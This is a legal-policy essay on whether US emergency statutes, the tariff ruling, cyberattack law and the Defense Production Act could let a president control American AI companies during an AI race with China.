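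Under current law, a president can keep an emergency in force by renewing it unless Congress acts to end it. Some Republicans have proposed reversing this. In Trump's first term, Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill under which an emergency would end automatically unless Congress voted to extend it. A new version, the House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), would also restrict later declarations by a president whose emergency Congress had not approved.

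### A foreign threat and foreign property

The National Emergencies Act covers 117 emergency statutes, and presidents use IEEPA more than any other. Besides declaring an emergency, a president who invokes IEEPA must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. The threat does not have to be military, so a president could plausibly say that China's progress in AI meets this test.

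IEEPA lets the president investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property, but only if a foreign country or one of its citizens has "any interest" in it. Under IEEPA, a president could stop an American company from selling an AI model to a Chinese customer or freeze a Chinese investor's shares in the company, but could not direct how the company uses a data center in which no foreigner has an interest. Congress made a similar distinction in 1917, when the original wartime trading act exempted credit for transactions carried out wholly within the United States.

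A government lawyer could try to get around the limit by relying on the words "any interest", because large American companies commonly have foreign shareholders, lenders or customers. IEEPA also lets a president "direct and compel" the "use" of property, so the lawyer might argue that a small foreign stake in a data center allows the president to decide who gets its computing power.

The wording leaves room for this argument, but the Supreme Court's decision on Trump's tariffs makes it harder to win. The majority described IEEPA's powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which doesn't cover running a data center for the American military. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also pointed out that the wartime law had let the government take ownership of foreign property since 1941, and that Congress left the words granting that power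 out of IEEPA in 1977. In 2001 Congress added a narrow power to confiscate, which depends on hostilities or an attack. If Congress was this careful about foreigners' property, it is unlikely to have given a president control of an American company because a foreigner owns a few shares.

### Technology as a national emergency

Presidents have already treated technological rivalry as an emergency under IEEPA. At first they aimed the law mainly at foreign governments, but Casey and colleagues note that its targets now include people who carry out malicious cyber activities. Three executive orders are especially relevant to an AI race:

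| Order | The threat | What officials may do | Renewal due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13694 (Obama, 2015) | Serious cyberattacks from abroad | Freeze the property of those responsible | April 1 |
| 13873 (Trump, 2019) | Foreign adversaries exploiting communications technology | Block transactions in technology linked to those adversaries | May 15 |
| 14105 (Biden, 2023) | China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI | Ban some American investments in Chinese technology, and require reports of others | August 9 |

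All three programs were operating in 2025. The investment rules took effect that January, and Trump amended the cyberattack order in June. The Commerce Department had already used the 2019 order to restrict Russian antivirus software and Chinese technology in cars. Under the National Emergencies Act, each emergency needed another renewal notice by its 2026 anniversary to stay in force. The investment restrictions no longer depend entirely on an emergency, because Congress put similar ones into its annual defense law in December 2025.

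Biden's order comes closest to declaring the AI race itself an emergency. He described the threat as China's progress in advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, which could strengthen its military, intelligence and surveillance. He did not accuse China of an attack, so a president who wanted to declare an emergency over the race would have a precedent. But Biden used the emergency only to keep American money and expertise out of Chinese companies, not to control what American companies built at home.

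An emergency does not remove the limits Congress wrote into IEEPA, even when the target is a foreign company. In 2020 Trump relied on the 2019 emergency to try to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges blocked the ban because IEEPA does not let a president restrict personal communications or the exchange of informational materials, such as films and publications. They did not need to question whether Chinese technology was a threat.

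### The tariffs of 2025

Trump's tariffs tested the same principle on a much larger scale. On February 1, 2025 he announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, based on emergencies that mainly concerned illegal drugs. On April 2 he declared another emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits, which he said had hollowed out American manufacturing. He imposed a tariff of at least 10% on goods from almost every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries.

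Tariffs on Chinese goods rose fastest. Trump set the drug tariff on most Chinese goods at 10%, then doubled it a month later. The trade tariff started at 34%. Within a week he raised it to 84%, and the next day to 125%, which brought the total with the drug tariff to 145%. The government did not tell the courts that this was a war, though many people called it a trade war.

Small businesses and 12 states sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose them in peacetime, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the government had not relied on the president's war powers, since the United States "is not at war with every nation in the world".

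This remark should not be given too much weight, because Roberts was explaining which arguments the government had made and did not define war. Read alone, it might suggest that a president could impose tariffs on one country by saying the United States was at war with it. Justice Neil Gorsuch addressed the question of war more directly in a separate opinion, writing that IEEPA "is not a wartime statute" and that Trump did not claim to be at war with the countries whose goods he taxed.

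The government argued that older cases recognized a president's inherent power to impose tariffs during armed conflict, and that Congress had written this power first into the wartime trading act and then into IEEPA. The majority replied that wartime cases could not establish a peacetime power, and that the chain of inferences from those cases to IEEPA was too weak. It did not decide what a president might do in an actual war. Even on the government's account, that power depended on armed conflict, which a trade war or an AI race does not involve.

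### What six justices agreed on

The government argued that IEEPA authorized tariffs because it lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Roberts, writing for six justices, rejected this argument mainly because of the law's wording. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, and none of them mentions tariffs or raises revenue. Many laws let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates the trading of securities but cannot tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

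The majority did not address whether drugs or trade deficits were real emergencies. The businesses had argued that neither was the "unusual and extraordinary" threat IEEPA requires, and a deficit that Trump called persistent does sound more like an ordinary condition. The government replied that judges may not review the declaration at all, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, called the businesses' argument insubstantial. A president could therefore declare an emergency over a technological race that had gone on for years, and a company challenging the declaration would have no Supreme Court ruling that judges may review it.

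The decision also left most of IEEPA's powers intact. Roberts declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, and he accepted that a president may prohibit imports. A president who wanted to keep Chinese AI products out of the United States could probably still ban them but could not use IEEPA to tax them.

### The three-justice passage on major questions

Roberts made another argument, which only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to say so clearly when it gives the executive branch a power of great economic or political importance. The Court had used the doctrine against Biden, for instance, when he tried to cancel $430 billion in student debt. Roberts thought the stakes were much higher with the tariffs. According to the government, they would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion and support international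 deals worth as much as $15 trillion.

Roberts refused to make an exception for emergencies, citing Justice Robert Jackson's warning about them in the steel case. Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading, a declaration no judge could review would give the president an unlimited power to tax, which only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop. Kavanaugh answered that Congress had more power than that, because either house could refuse to approve the money needed to carry out the tariffs.

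Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result without the major questions doctrine because she thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The passage on major questions therefore does not bind lower courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. A company challenging an emergency order could still cite the passage as persuasive reasoning.

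Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs: the three dissenters, Kagan and the two justices who joined her. That count is less helpful to a president who wants to control American companies, because the dissenters objected to using the doctrine in foreign affairs and have applied it to domestic policy before. They might regard an order to take over American data centers as domestic, even if the president issued it because of China. But Kavanaugh also cited the Court's approval of the military detention of an American citizen inside the United States, so he might classify a case by its connection to national security instead.

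### The case for the tariffs

Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, relied mainly on history. In 1971 President Richard Nixon imposed a 10% tariff on most imports. When importers sued, the government defended the tariff under the wartime trading act, which contained the same words about regulating importation, and an appeals court upheld it. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed President Gerald Ford to charge fees on imported oil under a law that let him "adjust" imports. Kavanaugh argued that when Congress reused the wartime act's wording in IEEPA a year later, everyone would have understood that it included tariffs.

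He also found it strange that, under the majority's reading, a president could block every import from China but could not impose a one-dollar tariff. In most situations, permission to forbid something does seem to include permission to allow it for a fee.

Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money for the government, a power the framers had deliberately reserved for Congress. His argument explains the odd result better than the wording of IEEPA does. The historical evidence is more evenly balanced. Kavanaugh was right that Nixon's tariff was recent and well known in 1977, but the majority could fairly reply that one ruling by a specialized appeals court had not settled the meaning of the phrase. No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the 48 years before Trump did.

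Thomas went further in a separate dissent, arguing that Congress may hand the president most of its powers over foreign trade without restriction, because importing goods is a privilege rather than a right. But he would not let Congress give away its power to make the rules for taking a person's life, liberty or property. His theory would therefore support a tariff on Chinese chips more strongly than an open-ended presidential power over American property.

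The nine justices disagreed only about what Congress had permitted, and none thought that the emergency itself had created a power to impose tariffs. Kavanaugh stressed that Trump claimed to be acting with permission from Congress, the first of Robert Jackson's three categories of presidential power, and had not asserted any power to impose the tariffs without it.

Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling might not greatly restrict tariffs, because Trump had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". Trump soon turned to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used for tariffs before. It allows tariffs of up to 15% for up to 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. The Congressional Research Service doubts that a trade deficit qualifies, and the government had told a court during the tariff litigation that section 122 had no obvious application to one. A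 president with many statutes to choose from can often find another, but it may have tighter limits, and under section 122 Trump could no longer set any rate for any length of time.

### Declaring an emergency over AI

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency". His speech had no legal effect, because only a president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that no vote followed. Sanders wants Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but his bill had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. He plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses.

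Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders was worried about jobs, privacy, democracy and, above all, the future of humanity. These dangers come largely from American companies. If a president declared an emergency over them, IEEPA would be of little use, since it requires a threat with a substantial foreign source. An emergency over China's AI could meet that requirement, but it would give the president power over foreign-linked transactions rather than over American companies in general.

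Other emergency laws might help a president, although reform advocates sometimes make them sound broader than they are. In *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, the watchdog group POGO counts more than 130 powers that a president can use by declaring an emergency, and says they include controlling industrial production and closing communications facilities. A declared emergency is enough to close radio stations, but not to take over wire networks under section 606 or plants under section 4882.

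Sanders cannot declare an emergency, but he sits in Congress, which can create the powers a declaration would unlock. A president could declare an emergency over AI immediately, without a vote or an agreed definition to satisfy, but would still need a statute that applied to the American companies.

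## Cyberattacks that stay below armed conflict

Chinese government hackers have spent years inside American water, energy and communications networks, and the American military operates inside its rivals' networks. An AI race does not in itself involve such hostile conduct. A cyberattack, which uses code to disrupt, damage or manipulate computers or data, can even destroy machinery. Since 2015 presidents have treated foreign cyberattacks as a national emergency, but the emergency declaration mainly lets officials freeze the property of those responsible. A president who wanted wartime powers over American companies would have to argue that cyberattacks amount to war.

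Most official statements on the subject concern American cyberattacks on other countries, so they do not directly cover what power a president gains when another country attacks the United States. But a government that does not regard its own cyberattacks as war will have trouble claiming that similar attacks by China have started a war.

### American cyberattacks and the war powers

The law professor Matthew Waxman argues in *Cyberattacks and the Constitution* that American cyberattacks are rarely exercises of the war powers and that "they might never be". He uses "war powers" to mean the hostile use of military force, and he does not count spying or mapping foreign networks as cyberattacks.

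Waxman starts from the reasons for requiring Congress to approve a war. One is that Americans die in wars. People who plant code in a foreign network are far from any enemy, and their work rarely puts even foreign lives directly at risk. Another is that an attack may provoke a violent response and draw the country into a larger war. Waxman cites crisis simulations in which cyberattacks seemed to create less pressure for violent retaliation than conventional attacks that did similar damage. In 2019, after Iran had shot down an American drone, the United States reportedly chose cyberattacks on Iranian military systems over air strikes, partly because officials thought cyberattacks were less likely to escalate the conflict.

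Waxman admits that there is little real-world experience with such attacks and that malicious code can spread far beyond its target. He also points out that economic sanctions can provoke a country to retaliate, yet nobody calls sanctions an exercise of war powers.

The weakness of Waxman's point about American lives is that it would also justify a remote campaign that killed thousands. The Trump administration used similar reasoning to defend its boat strikes. Waxman is aware of the problem, and he and Jack Goldsmith have warned that remote and nearly invisible attacks avoid the public debate that restrains presidents. But the argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for drones, because most cyberattacks do not kill anyone on either side.

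If a president who orders a cyberattack is not using war powers, some other power must justify it. Waxman suggests several, depending on the facts:

- The commander in chief can direct military activities that do not involve force. In 1941 Robert Jackson, then attorney general, advised that Franklin Roosevelt could have American forces train British pilots, because the president's command of the military exists in peace as well as in war.
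- The president conducts foreign relations, which can include a show of strength. Briefly shutting down a rival's network might resemble flying over its territory.
- Intelligence agencies have long carried out secret sabotage, and some cyberattacks look much like it.
- Interfering with the flow of data across borders might count as regulating foreign commerce, a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

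On this view, presidents still have wide freedom to order cyberattacks, but Waxman thinks much of that freedom comes from Congress's permission or silence. Congress therefore has a strong basis for setting rules, though a president who claimed a war power might resist them.

By contrast, the Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in March 2020 that its lawyers decide whether a cyber operation is authorized "using the analysis we apply to all other operations" (Ney, 2020, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*). To judge the president's own authority, they use the Office of Legal Counsel's (OLC's) test for air strikes and troop deployments. Ney added that the vast majority of military cyber operations do not amount to a use of force.

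Ney and Waxman start from different positions, but in practice both would let a president order most cyberattacks without a vote in Congress. Waxman notes that government lawyers have an incentive to compare cyberattacks with air strikes, because they already accept so many air strikes without approval from Congress.

In *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, the law professor Robert Chesney applies OLC's test to cyberattacks and finds that they would almost never count as war. He gives one possible exception, an operation that left a large population without electricity for a long time, but says even this is unclear under OLC's approach. He reaches a similar conclusion about "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution. As long as the executive branch looks mainly at the danger to American troops, a cyberattack alone will not start the 60-day limit. But he warns that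 this way of measuring war is becoming outdated as countries find more ways to coerce each other from a distance.

If American lawyers doubt that blacking out a foreign city would be a war, a president can hardly call a Chinese intrusion with no visible effect one. A government lawyer could fairly reply that OLC's test applies to what a president may start without Congress, rather than to what an enemy has already started. But the lawyer would then need another definition of war, and the Supreme Court's older definitions all depend on force.

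### What Congress has authorized

For years, officials in the executive branch also disagreed about which law governed its secret cyberattacks. The federal covert action statute requires the president to approve secret operations in writing and to inform the congressional intelligence committees, but it exempts "traditional military activities". *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute*, a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposed normally applying the statute to cyberattacks unless Congress had separately authorized force against the target. Some officials apparently took a similar view. A congressional report quoted in *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2018) found that such objections had restricted the Defense Department to operations it could carry out openly.

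Congress rejected this approach in the defense authorization act for 2019, which became law in August 2018, and added a broader law in 2022. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* contains all three provisions.

| Provision | Condition | What the military may do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1632 (2018) | The operation is "appropriately authorized" | Operate in cyberspace "short of hostilities" or away from areas of fighting, including in secret |
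| Section 1642 (2018) | Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people | Take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks |
| Section 1511 (2022) | Any foreign power is conducting such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure | Operate in foreign cyberspace to deter or defend against the attacks |

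In Section 1632, Congress "affirms" that the military may conduct cyber operations outside a conflict, and classifies secret ones as traditional military activities. But Congress also specified that the section does not authorize any specific operation. Chesney reads it as a way to end the dispute within the executive branch rather than as a new grant of power. Ney went a little further in 2020, when he included it in the "ample authorization" Congress had given the president.

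Section 1642 does authorize action. Suppose Chinese hackers began shutting down computers at American ports as part of a long series of attacks. Before 2018, a president who ordered Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to disable the hackers' servers would normally have relied on the commander in chief's constitutional authority. Now, if the president and the defense secretary find that China is conducting a campaign of attacks, they can respond with permission Congress has already given. This puts the order in the first of Jackson's three categories, where presidential power is greatest, and the president does not have to say that a war exists.

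The statute also reduces the need for a broad theory of inherent power. According to Chesney, Congress wanted to remove any doubt about the president's authority without conceding that the president had lacked it before. Operations the statute doesn't cover therefore remain possible under the president's own powers, and section 1642 expressly preserves the defense secretary's existing authority. A court would probably put a US cyberattack of that kind in Jackson's middle category rather than the lowest. A missile strike on the hackers would also need another justification, because Congress authorized a response only in cyberspace.

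How section 1642 relates to the War Powers Resolution of 1973 is less clear. Congress wrote that the section does not "affect" the Resolution. Chesney notes this could mean either that a response must stay below the level of hostilities or that section 1642 itself supplies the authorization the Resolution requires. The question may never arise, because the executive branch doubts that cyberattacks are ever hostilities.

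A president would find the trigger in section 1642 easy to meet because it depends on what the president and the defense secretary determine. Congress put no such wording in the law on seizing plants when war is imminent. Congress also used "attacks" loosely in section 1642, which covers attempts to influence American elections. An intrusion that had not yet damaged anything could plausibly be part of a campaign of attacks. This broad meaning suits a law that allows a limited response abroad, but it would be a poor guide to the meaning of "war" in a law that lets the government take over a plant.

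None of the three provisions gives a president control over American companies. The military may act only in foreign cyberspace, and section 1642 lets the defense secretary arrange for companies to share information about threats only "on a voluntary basis". A company resisting a takeover could argue that Congress had considered a long hostile campaign by China and chosen not to let the government compel companies. The argument is reasonable but limited, because the clause covers only information about hackers, not computing power or AI models.

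Ney drew a similar line between foreign and domestic action. The federal law against computer hacking exempts police and intelligence agencies but does not mention the military. Ney argued that it would be unreasonable to apply the law to authorized military operations "abroad against foreign actors". His reasoning would not cover a president's order for the military to break into an American company's computers.

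Congress knows more about these operations than the public does. The defense secretary must report certain ones to the armed services committees within 48 hours and brief Congress every quarter, but no one has to inform the public. Chesney and Waxman regard this system as a success for cooperation between the branches. Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, is more worried, arguing that officials can carry out many cyber operations before Congress has time to act, that most fall short of the "war" for which Congress must vote, and that committees disagree about who should supervise them. The statutes support Chesney and Waxman's view that Congress has been active, but cannot show whether the briefings change what presidents do.

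### Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon

Stuxnet, code that most experts attribute to the United States, is one of the clearest cases of a cyberattack that caused physical damage. It sabotaged the control systems at an Iranian nuclear plant and broke some of the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. The code later spread around the world by accident. Even so, Waxman thinks the operation resembled sabotage by intelligence agents more than a military attack.

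NotPetya caused much wider disruption. In 2017, hackers widely thought to be working for Russia released it against companies and government agencies in Ukraine. It then disabled computers in many other countries and interrupted business at companies unconnected to the conflict.

The hacking group Volt Typhoon is the most relevant of the three to a rivalry with China. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, date its campaign from mid-2021, when it began breaking into critical infrastructure on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with major US bases. In May 2023 the United States and its closest intelligence allies jointly warned about the group, and Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Investigators have linked this to a possible war over Taiwan.

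The FBI and the Justice Department disrupted one of the group's networks of hijacked devices in early 2024, but the group adapted. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen found the hackers routing their connections through short chains of hijacked routers and other devices. The hackers can rebuild a chain in less than two minutes, and they use it for about four hours on average before cleaning up. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including defense contractors, water and energy suppliers, railways and emergency services, and warned that the count is incomplete.

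US officials described similar activity by other Chinese hackers in 2026. In August the Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains that supported two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. MeriTalk reports that the court-authorized operation made both platforms inoperable. According to Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign*, the department linked them to QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group whose targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Justice Department itself. In early December, American officials told The New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several agencies' networks, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and the FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the tool can automate attacks on many organizations.

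| Case | What the code did | Damage comparable to a missile's |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Broke Iranian centrifuges | Yes, on a small scale |
| NotPetya | Disabled computers and interrupted trade in many countries | Doubtful, since the harm was mostly to data and business |
| Volt Typhoon | Gave hackers lasting access to American infrastructure | None reported |

Volt Typhoon's preparations may not even be a cyberattack under Waxman's definition, which excludes mapping networks for later use. Cyber Command also enters foreign networks, maps them and prepares for future operations there, under the strategy of "defending forward" that the Defense Department adopted in 2018. If a president said that China had started a war by doing this to the United States, China could say the same about the United States.

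Officials have publicly treated the Chinese intrusions as crimes. They asked judges for permission, seized domains and disabled hijacked devices, none of which requires a war. Cyber Command may also have responded under section 1642 without the public knowing, since it would report such a response to Congress. Either way, the executive branch could respond without claiming wartime powers at home.

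### When a cyberattack counts as an armed attack

The United Nations Charter forbids countries from using force against each other, but lets a country defend itself against an armed attack. Neither rule mentions computers. Ney said that to decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force, Defense Department lawyers ask whether it causes injury or physical damage that would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. The same test applies to operations by the United States and against it.

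A cyberattack that made a dam release its water onto a town would clearly meet this test, but stealing the dam's plans would not. The test is harder to apply to an attack like NotPetya, because a company whose computers stop working may lose more money than it would in a small bombing, even though its buildings are intact. Waxman would consider treating some attacks with widespread effects, such as temporarily shutting down a major electrical grid, as comparable to force. A narrow reading of Ney's test might exclude a blackout that caused no injuries or physical damage.

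The United States has repeatedly said that a sufficiently serious cyberattack would allow it to respond in self-defense, and many other powerful countries agree. In a 2023 speech, *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, the Department of Defense's top lawyer confirmed that the right of self-defense covers imminent armed attacks as well as actual ones. The speech also describes violations of international law that fall short of an armed attack. For instance, a country violates international law if it coerces another by manipulating its election results, even without using force. The victim may be able to respond with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law permits in response to another country's violation.

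Under international law, an act can therefore be hostile without being an armed attack, and most known cyber operations fall into this lower category. Congress used a looser standard in another part of the 2018 law. It declared a policy of responding to cyberattacks that are meant to have effects comparable to an armed attack, "whether individually or in aggregate", or to endanger a vital American interest. A president could cite this to argue that many small intrusions add up to one large attack. However, the policy covers how the government should use "all instruments of national power" and grants no new power over companies.

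Even if a cyberattack counted as an armed attack under the Charter, it would not necessarily start a war under the Constitution. Waxman points out that the Charter exists mainly to preserve peace between countries. The Constitution's rules on war also exist to keep the military under democratic control. A right of self-defense belongs to the United States as a country. The Charter does not determine whether the president or Congress may exercise that right, or what either may do to American citizens in the process.

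The executive branch relied on this difference when it approved the raid to capture Nicolás Maduro. A president who claimed full war powers at home because of an armed attack in cyberspace would have to explain why the two kinds of law should match in that case but not in the Maduro raid.

### An insurance case about NotPetya

American judges have had to decide whether a cyberattack was warlike, though not in a case about a president's power. The NotPetya malware reached the drug company Merck through Ukrainian accounting software and spread to about 40,000 of its computers. Merck asked its property insurers to cover about $1.4 billion in losses. Several refused because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents, and they argued that Russia was behind the attack.

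In *Merck & Co. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck. The judges read the exclusion as requiring some military action. An attack on a company that sold accounting software to ordinary businesses did not qualify, whether or not a government had ordered it. The remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, before the state's highest court heard their appeal.

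The decision seems very unhelpful to a president who wants to call a cyberattack a war. The judges did not think that even "warlike action in time of peace", which sounds broader than "war", covered one of the most damaging cyberattacks in history.

But judges read exclusions in insurance policies narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the company that bought the insurance, because the insurer usually writes the exclusions and could have been clearer. A court deciding whether China had attacked the United States would have no similar reason to favor one side, and might defer to the president on national security. The New Jersey judges were also interpreting a private contract under state law, and Merck was an accidental victim of an attack aimed at Ukraine. A deliberate attack on American power stations could lead to a different answer even under the same policy.

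The case is more useful for the judges' method. They could assume that a hostile government carried out NotPetya without concluding that it was an act of war, and they did not need to know what the president thought of the attack. Judge Leslie Southwick took a similar approach to the proclamation about the Venezuelan gang.

### What an attack would change at home

A cyberattack that killed many Americans or wrecked the power grid would give a president a much better argument than Volt Typhoon does. The president could cite the *Prize Cases* to strike back without waiting for Congress, possibly with conventional weapons. Southwick's definition of an invasion could also include modern methods of attack.

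The president would still need a statute to take over American companies, as in the steel case, but a destructive cyberattack would make several statutes easier to use. It would be good evidence of a "threat of war", which allows the president to take over wire networks, and perhaps that war was "imminent", which allows the president to seize plants. It might also satisfy the part of IEEPA that allows confiscation after an attack on the United States, which does not say that the attack must be armed. But that part covers only the property of foreigners involved in the attack.

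Intrusions that have not damaged anything are weaker evidence. Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure suggests that China is preparing for a possible war, but countries prepare for many wars that they never fight. The campaign has lasted more than five years without leading to war, so it is hard to call a war imminent. A president could more plausibly call the campaign a threat of war, especially if intelligence showed that China was about to move against Taiwan. The president's evidence would then be the coming military conflict, and the intrusions would matter as part of the preparations for it.

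## An AI race with China, tested step by step

The AI rivalry between the United States and China consists mostly of research, investment and trade restrictions, and hacking is only a small part of it. A president who called the whole rivalry a war would have to explain why the two governments were also holding talks about AI and trading in the chips that run it.

### The rivalry in late 2026

American officials openly describe an AI race with China. President Donald Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American AI companies had to keep their lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But "race" is not a legal term, and neither man claimed a war power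 in these remarks.

The United States also restricts the computing power China can get. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. China may still buy the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American company Nvidia, with a license. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. The two countries have also proposed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. Trade with the enemy would normally be unlawful in a legal state of war, so a government that licenses AI chips for China is not treating it as an enemy in that sense.

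The talks on AI became more formal in 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. Some people compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", although Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

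In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They held hands and briefly hugged, as Ng (2026) describes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip rules and an unfinished tariff deal could soon test the relationship.

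Friendly meetings are weak evidence of peace. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026, but Trump resumed the bombing in July. A crisis channel may even suggest that officials fear a conflict. The chip trade is better evidence of peace, because a president cannot easily say that the country is fighting a war over AI while his officials approve sales of AI hardware to China.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

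In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that applies in peacetime, to make an American AI company work on the military's terms. The company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Defense Department contract that barred uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the act unless the company agreed by that Friday.

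*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Hegseth was probably referring to Title I of the act. The threat concerned the title's broader power to make a company accept a contract and to "allocate" materials, services and facilities, not its routine use to get government orders for existing products filled first, which Anthropic did not dispute. Officials used the broader power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but otherwise it is largely untested.

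The main legal question was whether Claude without the contract's restrictions would be the same product. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and that Title I lets a president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the act's regulations, a company may normally reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

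A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Anthropic could also claim that the order forced it to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein compares such a demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge refused in one of those cases, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Rozenshtein also expects the major questions doctrine to count against a broad reading of the act, though only three justices endorsed the part of the tariff decision that applied it.

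None of these arguments depends on a war. President Joe Biden had already used another part of the act, also without a war, to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. The government would not necessarily have to win in court, either. Disobeying an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a judge for quick relief, and a credible threat may change its mind before then. He also points out that Hegseth contradicted himself by calling Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain while threatening to treat its product as essential to national defense.

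Congress has been keeping the Defense Production Act in force through short extensions. In December 2025 it moved the act's expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then extended the act to December 11, 2026, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Trump signed that law on September 2, after the Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. Most of the act will lapse on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

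When the act lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new contracts with priority status, though they could arguably keep placing priority orders under existing contracts. A president who lost Title I might be more tempted to claim a war power instead. But he would be claiming a power that Congress had let expire, which is uncomfortably close to what Harry Truman did when he seized the steel mills. The president could reply that Congress had only missed a deadline, not refused him the power, and that would be a fair point if the lapse lasted only a few days.

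A pending House bill would limit Title I's priority powers to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. If it became law, a president who wanted priority for military AI work would probably have to declare an emergency over the race, but still would not have to call it a war.

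### Why a race might be enough

A president's lawyers could argue that these statutes are irrelevant. Their best argument starts from the *Prize Cases*, in which the Supreme Court treated war as a fact that can exist without a declaration. A president may answer an attack without waiting for Congress because the attack might destroy the country or force it to submit. If a Chinese AGI could break into every American military network, or design weapons that no existing defense could stop, China might be able to dictate terms without firing a shot. The United States would then be in the position of a country that had lost a war, even though the attack its president was waiting for had never come.

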